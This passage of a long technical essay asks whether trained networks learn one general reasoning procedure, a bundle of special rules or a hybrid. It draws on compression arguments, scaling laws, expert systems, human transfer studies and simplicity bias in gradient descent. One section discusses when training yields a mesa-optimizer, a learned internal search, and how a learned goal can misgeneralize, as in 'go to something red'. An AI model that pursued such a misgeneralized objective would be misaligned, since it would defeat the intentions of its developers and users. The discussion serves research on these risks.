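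The shortest solution is thus a hybrid of a broad rule, some narrower rules and a list of facts. A general procedure alone is shortest only where it makes no mistakes, as in long multiplication, and a bundle of special procedures is shortest only where no pattern covers enough cases to save more bits than it takes to describe. *Meaningful Information* describes a theoretical counterpart, in which the shortest description of any object can take the form of a machine followed by a program for that machine to run. But the theorem doesn't specify how much of the length belongs to the machine, so it doesn't determine how general the best solution is.

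A learner tends to store more detail as it gets more data. Grünwald considers a learner that fits polynomials to noisy measurements of an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly. With few measurements, the shortest total description uses a simple polynomial. As measurements accumulate, small errors recur often enough to be worth correcting, and the learner chooses increasingly complex polynomials. So a system that prefers short descriptions can still grow large. When a network trains on trillions of words, a great many special rules can save more bits than they take to store, even if the network also has a general procedure.

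### Search as a compressed policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) contains the best-known version of the compression argument in AI safety. The paper examines when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some internal objective. It gives two reasons to expect search, one based on the diversity of tasks and the other on compression.

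The argument from diversity starts from a measure of selection. One bit of optimisation power halves the set of candidates, so 10 bits narrow 1,024 candidates down to one. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them all on tuning responses in advance, which gives each instance P/N bits. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits of its own whenever it runs. Each instance then gets

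(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible.

For example, let P be 10,000, and suppose a search procedure uses 5,000 of it and contributes 50 bits to each instance. With 10 instances, tuning alone gives each one 1,000 bits, while tuning and search together give 550. With 1,000 instances, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the combination gives 55. The two are equal at 100 instances. This is again a break-even point, beyond which enough instances share the search procedure to justify its fixed size.

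Hubinger and colleagues assume much of what their model is meant to show, however. They assume that the number of bits needed to build the search procedure doesn't depend on N, because optimisation looks the same in every environment. This amounts to assuming that all 100 domains fit. They also assume that tuning for one instance is useless for every other, which is the worst case for heuristics. But a chess player who has learned to protect the king can use that lesson in millions of positions. They call it a toy model and acknowledge that N is vague, since the same environment can be divided into a few broad situations or many detailed ones.

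The argument from compression needs fewer assumptions. A search procedure is a short way of writing down all the actions it would choose. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but one strategy, searching ahead guided by heuristics, works well in all three. By contrast, a system that has to learn random labels gains nothing from compression.

A general procedure can take fewer bits than a specific one even when there is only one training task. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a learner that must solve a single long maze. If the route has 10,000 forks with two branches each, listing the turns takes 10,000 bits, and a program that can solve any maze may take fewer. A learner with a strong enough preference for short programs could therefore become able to solve every maze after training on one. They add that a penalty on running time would instead favor answers worked out in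 advance.

### Does a short, successful policy have to plan?

An even shorter procedure for many mazes is to keep one hand on the left wall. In a maze without loops, this always reaches the exit, though often by a roundabout route. It works in endlessly many mazes, but it involves no planning.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair uses this example to explain the more general question of whether a system that reliably brings about some outcome in many environments must have the internal structure of an agent. He defines that structure as a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to select among the results. Behaviour alone can't settle the question, because a lookup table could imitate a planner exactly.

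But with ten possible observations at each step, the table would need about 10²⁰ rows to cover 20 steps. At one bit per row, it would take up around 15 million times as much space as the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* argues that memory and training data are finite in practice, so a system that relies on stored responses will fail when a problem demands a specific and novel solution.

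Altair therefore proposes a limit on description length. He hopes that as we lengthen the test, raise the required performance and tighten the limit, the policies that still perform well enough within the limit will look more and more like agents. The limit can't be too tight, since a ten-line program can't do much. Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined "agent structure" precisely enough for the statement to be true or false.

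*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, shows what has been proved so far. It models policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time. The environment and the set of goals both keep growing. A finite table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on a default action, so in the long run its performance can't grow faster than that of a constant policy, one that always takes the same action. Any policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy therefore can't be a table. Its automaton must contain at least two loops that lead to different actions, which means it treats infinitely many inputs alike because of some pattern in them.

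That rules out tables, but it doesn't require a planner. An automaton that takes one action if the last symbol is 0 and another if it is 1 has the loops. A large set of heuristics would have them too, if some of its rules covered unlimited numbers of cases.

*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* argues for a much stronger conclusion, that fixed heuristics are enough for limited domains but a universal system needs an internal process of optimisation to produce the right heuristics for any new domain. This is plausible for a system that has to cope with *any* domain, but no actual system can, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. For a broad but limited range of domains, the shortest adequate policy might combine fixed heuristics with optimisation, or it might be a set of rules that each cover many cases.

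The theorems of Richens and colleagues do not fill the gap, because a world model is only one part of Altair's definition and a table would satisfy the theorems too. The term "world model" is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one.

### When computation is limited

A very short program can play chess perfectly. It considers every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The program would hardly need to change for a larger board, while a table listing the best move in every position would become vastly larger. No computer could finish running the program, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by that measure it is an excellent solution.

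Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit to the two-part description. Among programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected length of the data given the program. The length of that program, which they call epiplexity, measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract. The remaining bits describe what looks random to that learner.

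Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly and had little to learn, while on rule 30 they made no progress. On rule 54 they kept improving and learned a great deal of structure. The three rules are equally short, but what a limited learner needs to know to predict them differs greatly.

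In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly, while others worked through the intermediate rows one step at a time. When computation was scarce, the direct models gave the shorter total description. Their programs grew longer as computation increased, apparently because they were learning more about gliders (patterns that travel along the row) and what happens when gliders collide. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models gave the shorter total description, and the total length dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned the underlying rule and were applying it repeatedly.

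So on the same task, a learner with little computing power did best with something like a bundle of special rules, while a learner with more did best with one compact procedure. This seriously complicates step 2. Physical law is short and every field shares it, but chemists and lawyers can rarely work from it directly. G in the break-even formula therefore has to be the length of a shared procedure that can run in the time available, which will usually be longer than the shortest shared procedure because it needs shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues consider the sudden switch to a simple rule unusual. With natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure for a model to store, across the physically realistic range.

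Using what domains share can also save a learner time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider a solver that can check whether an answer is right. Such a solver can eventually succeed without training, for example by trying every possible proof of a theorem, so training can only make it faster. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the mutual information between the training data and the solution. Each shared bit can therefore halve the search time, and 20 shared bits can make the search about a million times faster. So a common procedure might be worth learning even where it saves little space.

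### What the bit count leaves out

Description length depends on the language of the description. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are, but that constant can be large. If another language made the shared procedure in the worked example 100,000 bits longer, the break-even point would move from 20 domains to 120, and the bundle of special procedures would be shorter at 100. With thousands of suitable domains, the shared procedure would be shorter in either language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which develops description-length objectives for transformers, the networks behind current language models, proves that some two-part codes compress every data set at least as well as any other, up to a constant.

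Nobody can calculate the true figures, because no program can find the shortest description of every data set. Any measured length is only an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues came close to measuring s, the number of bits a task still needs once a general system is available. They took language models that had finished the first stage of pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and looked for the shortest additions that would adapt them to particular tasks. These additions were compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights. For Olmo3-32B, 4,358 bits, equivalent to about 545 characters of plain text, were enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without additions, the three models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. They did not count the bits in the Python language or its libraries, so their results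 depend heavily on what the description language already contains.

The measurement seems to favour the shared procedure, but the other two quantities are unknown. The model's 32 billion weights take up about 512 billion bits at two bytes each. If a separate solution for each task took 10 million bits, the model would have to serve about 51,000 tasks before it took fewer bits than the separate solutions. Both figures are very uncertain, because the raw size of a network overstates the information in it and Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate how long a program would have to be without the model. A small s could also come from a bundle of separate skills, since 20 bits are enough to pick one skill out of a million.

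Finally, the shortest solution to past tasks may fail on new ones. Grünwald defends the preference for simple hypotheses as a sensible strategy when data are scarce, and denies that it rests on a belief that the world is simple. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach the door in each of a series of mazes, where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" fit the training equally well. If redness takes fewer bits to describe than doors do, "go to something red" is the shorter policy, but it will fail when the doors are blue.

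Learning more structure does not guarantee better performance on other tasks either. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. The models that saw the position first had the harder task and absorbed more structure. They later judged the strength of positions considerably better, but they were no better at chess puzzles. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) also notes that training cannot always take a model from one task to another, even when the two are similar by most measures.

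The same problem can affect a procedure that works in every domain the system has seen. Compression uses anything the training tasks have in common, including accidents of how people chose them. For instance, if all the problems come from exams, they all have solutions, whether they are about chemistry or law. A shared procedure that never checks whether a problem can be solved would be shorter than one that does, and it would score just as well in training.

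## The rival account of competence as many special rules

A procedure shared across many kinds of problem takes fewer bits to store than a separate rule for each, but a large network may not need to save that space. If it has room for a separate rule for nearly every kind of problem it will be given, it can answer questions about chemistry, chess and contracts without a common procedure, and its competence would look general to someone who saw only its answers.

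Special rules can do far better than a lookup table, which is useless for any input it doesn't contain, so the limits of lookup tables are not a reason to dismiss this account.

### How special rules can cover a wide field

A table of sines with one entry for each degree from 0 to 90 has 91 entries. Someone who knows no trigonometry can use it to estimate the sine of 37.4 degrees by interpolation, going four-tenths of the way from the entry for 37 to the entry for 38. The error is never more than 0.00004. Navigators and engineers relied on tables like this for centuries.

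Interpolation needs known cases close to the new one, so it requires a huge number of them when a problem depends on many quantities. With ten independent quantities and 91 values for each, a table of every combination would need about 39 quintillion entries. But real problems are concentrated in small parts of the space of possible problems. Most people who visit a family doctor have one of a fairly short list of complaints, so rules for those complaints and their common variations can handle many visits. When a network trains on trillions of words, its examples are densest in the regions where users' questions tend to fall.

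Rules can also work in sequence. One might translate a French noun into English, another form the plural, and a third put the result in capitals. A system with 1,000 such rules could run them in a billion sequences of three, so it could solve many problems it never saw in training. However, something has to pick the right sequence. The system is still a bundle if narrow rules do this too, for instance by forming the plural whenever the word "several" comes before the noun, but it is a hybrid if one procedure does it for every domain.

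Sharing a procedure saves fewer bits in current language models than a simple count suggests. A transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. *Searching for Search* points out that a transformer that uses a subroutine at several stages of one prediction has to learn it separately for each stage. A search that evaluates chess positions at ten successive layers therefore needs ten learned copies of the evaluation, which increases G, the size of the shared procedure. The essay presents it as a serious possibility that transformers just use "a giant bag of heuristics". The duplication is less of a problem when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model runs the text through the same layers again for each new token.

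*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes pretrained models as "amortized approximators of the data distribution". "Amortized" means training does the computation in advance and the finished model reuses the results. The description covers only pretraining, and the essay warns that reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that scores well, changes the picture again.

### Smooth progress from separate skills

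As language models get bigger, their average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly, yet particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explained both facts by supposing that networks learn many separate skills, which it called quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

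Rank the skills from most to least used, and let p(k) be the share of examples that need the skill at rank k. The model assumes a power law,

p(k) = C / k^(α + 1),

where α is a positive number and C makes the shares add up to one. Suppose each example needs one skill, and has loss b before the network learns that skill and a smaller loss a afterwards. Once the network has learned the n commonest skills, its avoidable loss comes entirely from examples that need a rarer one:

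L(n) − a = (b − a) × [p(n + 1) + p(n + 2) + …] ≈ (b − a) × C / (α n^α).

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. So if the frequency of skills falls with exponent α + 1, the avoidable loss falls with exponent α.

With α at 0.4, the 100 most common skills cover about 87% of examples, the top 1,000 about 95%, and the top 10,000 about 98%. A network that had learned only these common skills would seem competent at almost everything while lacking many rare ones.

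The same reasoning links loss to network size. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to the number of weights N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−α). Data are a tighter constraint, because rare skills seldom appear in them. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, learning ten times as many skills takes 10^(α + 1) times as much data, or about 25 times when α is 0.4. The avoidable loss then falls as D^(−α/(α + 1)), where D is the amount of data.

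Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. Even here the theory was only approximately right, since loss fell as a power of the number of training steps with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29.

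The evidence from language is weaker. Across six Pythia models of different sizes, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, so halving the loss takes a model about 4,200 times as large. The theory then implies that skill frequencies fall with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 predictions by the smallest model and grouped those that would change its weights in similar directions during training. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which is within the researchers' margin of error of the predicted value. But that margin was at least 0.2, and the same method gave about 1.1 on the artificial data, where the true exponent was 1.4.

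Michaud and colleagues also found that the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. That could mean that most predictions use many skills, or that learning isn't discrete. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this account. Networks in its experiments gradually learned internal features that did not visibly improve performance, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Scores can therefore jump suddenly even when the learning behind them was gradual.

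Other researchers have tested the formulas. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns skills in sequence, starting some only when others are finished. This makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

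Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights repeatedly on small amounts of text. Extra data helped large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla law, the standard formula, predicts equal help because it adds separate terms for model size and data. A formula from the quantization model, in which size and data jointly limit the number of skills, had a typical error of 0.0125, against 0.0265 for Chinchilla. A softened version reduced the error to 0.0080.

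That is a success for the idea of a limited stock of learnable skills, but it doesn't show that the skills are separate. Xu and colleagues mention another theory that yields the same scaling properties. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* unifies the quantization model with an older explanation, in which a network approximates a smooth function more and more closely. Loss curves alone aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

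The evidence most strongly challenges the assumption that skills are independent. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models from four families. Some tasks combined others, such as changing "write" to "writing" and then putting it in capitals. Models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean identical orders. In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. The learning orders were substantially less similar across models when success was defined as a fraction of each model's own best score rather than a fixed level of accuracy.

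Liu and colleagues could also use tasks with similar internal representations to predict how a model's accuracy on a combined task would develop. Predictions based only on simple tasks were worse, which suggests that combined tasks have something in common beyond their parts. This common element could be a general ability to combine skills, or just similar habits of combination. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites further work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

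The quantization model allows for one of the skills to be general. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum broadly enough to include a module that retrieves a fact or one that carries out an algorithm. A reasoning procedure that helps in every domain would be used very often, so a network should learn it early if it can learn it as one piece. The model explains how a collection of special rules could improve smoothly, but a mix of special rules and general procedures could improve in the same way.

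### The General Problem Solver and the knowledge principle

AI researchers tried the opposite design first, with one method for every task. In 1959 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described the General Problem Solver, or GPS, a program that compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action wasn't yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the next goal.

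By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, simple integrals and proofs in logic. But for each task, people had to specify the objects, the actions and which differences each action reduced. Even then, GPS could solve only small problems, because larger ones had too many possibilities for it to search.

Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford had more success by giving programs specialists' knowledge. Their program DENDRAL, begun in 1965, used chemists' rules to infer the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation on ten meningitis cases, experts found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists on the medical faculty.

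In 1987, Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum stated the general lesson as the knowledge principle, which holds that a program performs at a high level mainly because of its specific knowledge of its domain, including concepts, facts and heuristics. General reasoning methods, they argued, contribute comparatively little.

But these expert systems also had a general part. MYCIN had a small inference program that chained its medical rules together, and its developers reused that program, without the medical rules, for other domains such as lung function. In the break-even formula, G was small and s, what each domain needs for itself, was large. The knowledge principle is strong evidence about how much of a competent system is general and how much is specific to a domain, and it fits a hybrid of the two very well.

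Lenat and Feigenbaum also knew that expert systems were brittle. Lenat liked to describe a program for skin diseases that would diagnose a rusty car with measles. He and Feigenbaum proposed that a system in an unexpected situation should fall back on more general knowledge, or on analogies with distant fields. Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to supply this knowledge by hand. Its staff eventually entered more than 20 million assertions but did not produce the broadly capable system he had hoped for.

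All these programs were built by hand, so they are limited evidence about training. GPS shows that researchers in 1959 couldn't write down a powerful general method, but gradient descent might find one that nobody can write down. Likewise, the failures of expert systems are weak evidence against the bundle account, because 500 rules from interviews with doctors are a poor model of whatever a network stores in billions of weights.

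Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods relying on search and learning had repeatedly beaten hand-coded expertise once computers became fast enough. This history concerns general methods for building a system, though defenders of general reasoning sometimes cite it as support for their view. A general learning method can still produce a bundle of special rules.

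### Practice that stays where it is

Experiments on people are more relevant to the question, because people learn. In 1901, when many schools still defended Latin and geometry as general exercise for the mind, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested how far practice on one task carries over to others. A few people practised estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres until they were much more accurate. They improved 44% as much on other shapes of similar size as on the practised rectangles, and 30% as much on rectangles of 140 to 300 square centimetres. In another experiment, people who had practised judging the lengths of lines of up to an inch and a half got no better at judging lines of 6 to 12 inches.

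Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two tasks have identical elements. Their experiments were small and lacked untrained control groups. But in 1924 Thorndike followed more than 8,000 high-school pupils for a year and found that their choice of subjects made very little difference to their gains on a test of thinking.

Charles Judd had reported a different result in 1908. He taught some boys how water bends light, then had them and a group of untaught boys throw darts at an underwater target. With the target 12 inches deep, the two groups did equally well. When he moved it to 4 inches, the boys who knew the principle adapted much faster. Judd gave few figures, but a 1941 repetition with air rifles also found an advantage for those who had learned the principle.

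A follower of Thorndike can reply that the law of refraction is itself an element common to both depths. That seems right. Identical elements are then the same thing as shared structure, and the remaining dispute is over how abstract the elements can be and how readily a learner uses them. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied the second question in the early 1980s. They asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided. Among those who had first read about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress along several roads, about 30% found it, rising to about 75% after a hint to use the story. Many people remembered the useful structure but didn't apply it until they were told to.

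Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have collected the modern evidence in a series of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They express effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 would move an average pupil to about the 69th percentile.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's 2016 analysis of 24 studies, with about 5,200 pupils, found that chess lessons raised scores on school and cognitive tests by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. Almost none of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so excitement about the lessons could account for some of the gain. A trial by John Jerrim and colleagues in 100 English primary schools found an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations on mathematics a year after the chess lessons ended.

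Sala and Gobet (2017) found that music lessons had an average effect of 0.16 across 38 studies, with smaller effects in better-designed ones. Working-memory training, in which children practice holding and manipulating items in mind, improved performance on similar memory tasks by 0.46 but on more distant abilities by only 0.12. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music and chess. They found zero effect on distant skills after correcting for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results.

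These results are solid, but they are weaker evidence against a general process than they might seem. Participants, even children, have already been learning for years. If they already use one way of reasoning across tasks, a few dozen hours of chess will mostly add knowledge of chess. If there is a general process, transfer should be greatest while the learner is still acquiring it, and training studies on people start long after that. A neural network starts from random weights, so experimenters can observe the whole period.

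Schooling is longer and more varied than any of these courses, and it seems to have wide effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's 2018 meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people found that an extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points. But a 2015 study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary found that gains over a lifetime fitted improvement in particular skills better than improvement in one general ability. Broad training can raise scores on many tests by teaching many particular skills.

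### Ruthenis on language models

In 2023, Thane Ruthenis defended the idea of a single core of general intelligence. He is also among the clearest advocates of the bundle account for current AI. The two positions are compatible because he thinks such a core exists but language models don't have it.

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis argues that models can be excellent at one task and bad at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could do the second. He infers that their competence covers "individual points in the problem-space, plus these points' immediate neighbourhoods", which they reach by interpolation. He thinks they fail at long projects because the situation drifts too far from the templates they memorised. He expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for fixed tasks, but not to generalise much beyond domains where answers are easy to check.

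*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes the related argument that models still lack a critical core of learning. Its evidence is that people quickly learn to operate existing robots by remote control, while developers must collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes.

Ruthenis wrote that AI solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions. In September 2025, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he called the progress "indisputable" but was more confident than ever that language models would not scale to general intelligence. In *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, his fuller update, he gave about an 80% chance that they can't even automate research on language models, 10% that general intelligence suddenly emerges in them, and 5% that they already have it.

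In the update, Ruthenis also largely withdraws the exception. He argues that models could automate formal mathematics without new ideas, because they can hold far more in working memory than a person and draw on an enormous number of theorems and tricks. A model may find an obscure result that fits where a human would have to invent something. He thinks founding a field such as information theory is a different kind of task.

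Progress since then counts against the original case, in which Ruthenis expected templates to fail on long projects and hard-to-check work. Benjamin Todd, reviewing AI forecasts in October 2026, put the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 94% by September. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported in November that public models could complete software tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and that they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

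A large enough bundle of rules could still account for much of this, especially if the rules combine well. But the account risks explaining any success after the fact by pointing to a similar problem in the training data. Ruthenis's remaining test is innovation, which he admits he can't define precisely. One commenter on *A Bear Case* complained that the observations Ruthenis would accept as counter-evidence already amounted to general intelligence.

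### Predictions that could separate the accounts

A useful test has to specify in advance what would count as a failure. It also has to allow for hybrids, which combine a shared procedure with special rules and behave differently depending on how much they use the shared procedure. A single strange mistake proves little, since a hybrid can lack a fact or apply the wrong special rule. Patterns over many tasks are more informative, particularly when researchers know what the system trained on or can disable parts of it.

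| | General process | Bundle of heuristics | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer** | Training in one domain improves distant ones, especially early on | Improvement stops at tasks that use the same rules or facts | Distant domains improve in the steps they share, but each still needs its own knowledge |
| **Uneven ability** | Scores mostly follow how difficult a problem is | Scores follow how common similar problems were in training, even for nearly identical tasks | Gaps appear where special knowledge is missing, and shrink when someone supplies it |
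| **Errors on unfamiliar problems** | Slips become more frequent as solutions get longer, while the method stays sound | The system answers a familiar problem that resembles the new one, and accuracy drops sharply away from known cases | A sound plan fails because of a missing fact or an unsuitable special rule |
| **Internal circuits** | The same circuits do essential work in many domains | Disabling a circuit harms only a narrow range of inputs | Shared circuits draw on many narrow ones, and disabling the shared ones harms many domains |

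## Whether gradient descent favours the shorter solution

A general process, a bundle of heuristics and a hybrid could all score well on the same training examples, so the score doesn't determine which one a network learns. Step 3 of the argument is that training tends to produce the one with the shortest description. But gradient descent only reduces the error, plus any penalty the engineers have added. It doesn't measure description length, so if it favours short solutions, it must do so indirectly.

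### Why simple solutions take up more room

The prevailing view is that gradient descent itself favours solutions that generalise. According to a rival explanation, the volume hypothesis, trained networks do well on new examples mainly because the solutions that generalise take up far more of the space of possible weights. For example, in a network with 100 weights, each either on or off, one solution might need 20 particular weights to be right and another might need 30. The first leaves 80 weights free, so 2^80 settings produce it, while only 2^70 settings produce the second. A program that picked settings at random would find the first solution 1,024 times as often.

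This connects directly to description length, because the first solution takes 20 bits to specify and the second takes 30. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the information in a network by the negative logarithm of the solution's volume. It estimates that random weights would match the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language model, about once in 10^360,000,000 tries. All useful networks are extremely rare in this sense, so the hypothesis is about which are less rare than others.

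*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured such differences in a tiny network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros. The researchers drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some appeared many times, whereas if all functions had been equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. A curve fitted to the counts implied that the most likely function was about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the least likely.

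To measure simplicity, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and calculated the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when earlier patterns keep repeating. All the frequent functions had low complexity. This agrees with a general result that the probability of a mapping's output is at most 2^(−*a*K + *b*), where K is the output's approximate complexity and *a* and *b* depend on the mapping. The result implies that if a mapping is biased, the bias must be towards simple outputs, but it doesn't prove that any given mapping is biased.

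That experiment did not show whether the bias causes good performance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by weakening the bias. They drew the initial weights from a wider range, which reduces the preference for simple functions in networks with a certain type of unit. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias did well and those with the weaker bias did much worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

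A modest change in the bias matters this much because the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity. There are 2^50 times as many 100-bit functions as 50-bit ones. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to compute a function of either complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this balance in the strongly biased networks. If each extra bit instead divides the probability by only 2^0.8, the 100-bit functions are together about 1,000 times as likely as the 50-bit ones. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, yet training usually ended at a function more complex than the target.

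The same change also harmed networks trained on standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs. This is good evidence that a bias towards simple functions helps networks generalise. Its relevance to a general reasoning process is less clear. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from further biases that the training method introduces.

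### Does training behave like random sampling?

Gradient descent starts from one set of weights and moves downhill on the loss rather than drawing weights at random, so it could systematically miss large regions of weight space or favour small ones. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) estimated how often training arrives at a particular function and how often random weights that fit the training data express that function. The two probabilities correlated closely across a range of networks and datasets, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

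Later work found larger differences. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights until they found networks that classified every training example correctly, which is feasible only with a few dozen examples. Widening the networks improved those trained by gradient descent but hardly affected the random ones. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a similar result for matrix factorisation, a simplified mathematical model of a network in which random sampling generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

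Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They borrowed a technique from statistical physics to estimate volumes for training sets too large for random guessing, in networks whose weights had only two possible values. For one network of about 76,000 weights, the results on handwritten digits were:

| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
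|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for every network and dataset tested, though in a few cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600. So gradient descent adds a helpful bias of its own, which matters most when data are scarce. Extending this trend to language models with billions of weights and trillions of words of training data would be a very long extrapolation.

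Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that training picks solutions strictly in proportion to their volume, but they consider a looser version plausible, in which volume determines which broad region of weight space training reaches. To test the hypothesis, they trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by encouraging mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalised worse and had a smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts.

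### Complexity that rises in steps

When weights can vary continuously, a solution's volume depends on how precisely it has to work. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, therefore looks at how fast the volume shrinks as the required precision increases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this into a measure for individual solutions. Take a solution that no small change improves, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose error is at most ε higher. Apart from a logarithmic factor, for small ε,

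V(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient.

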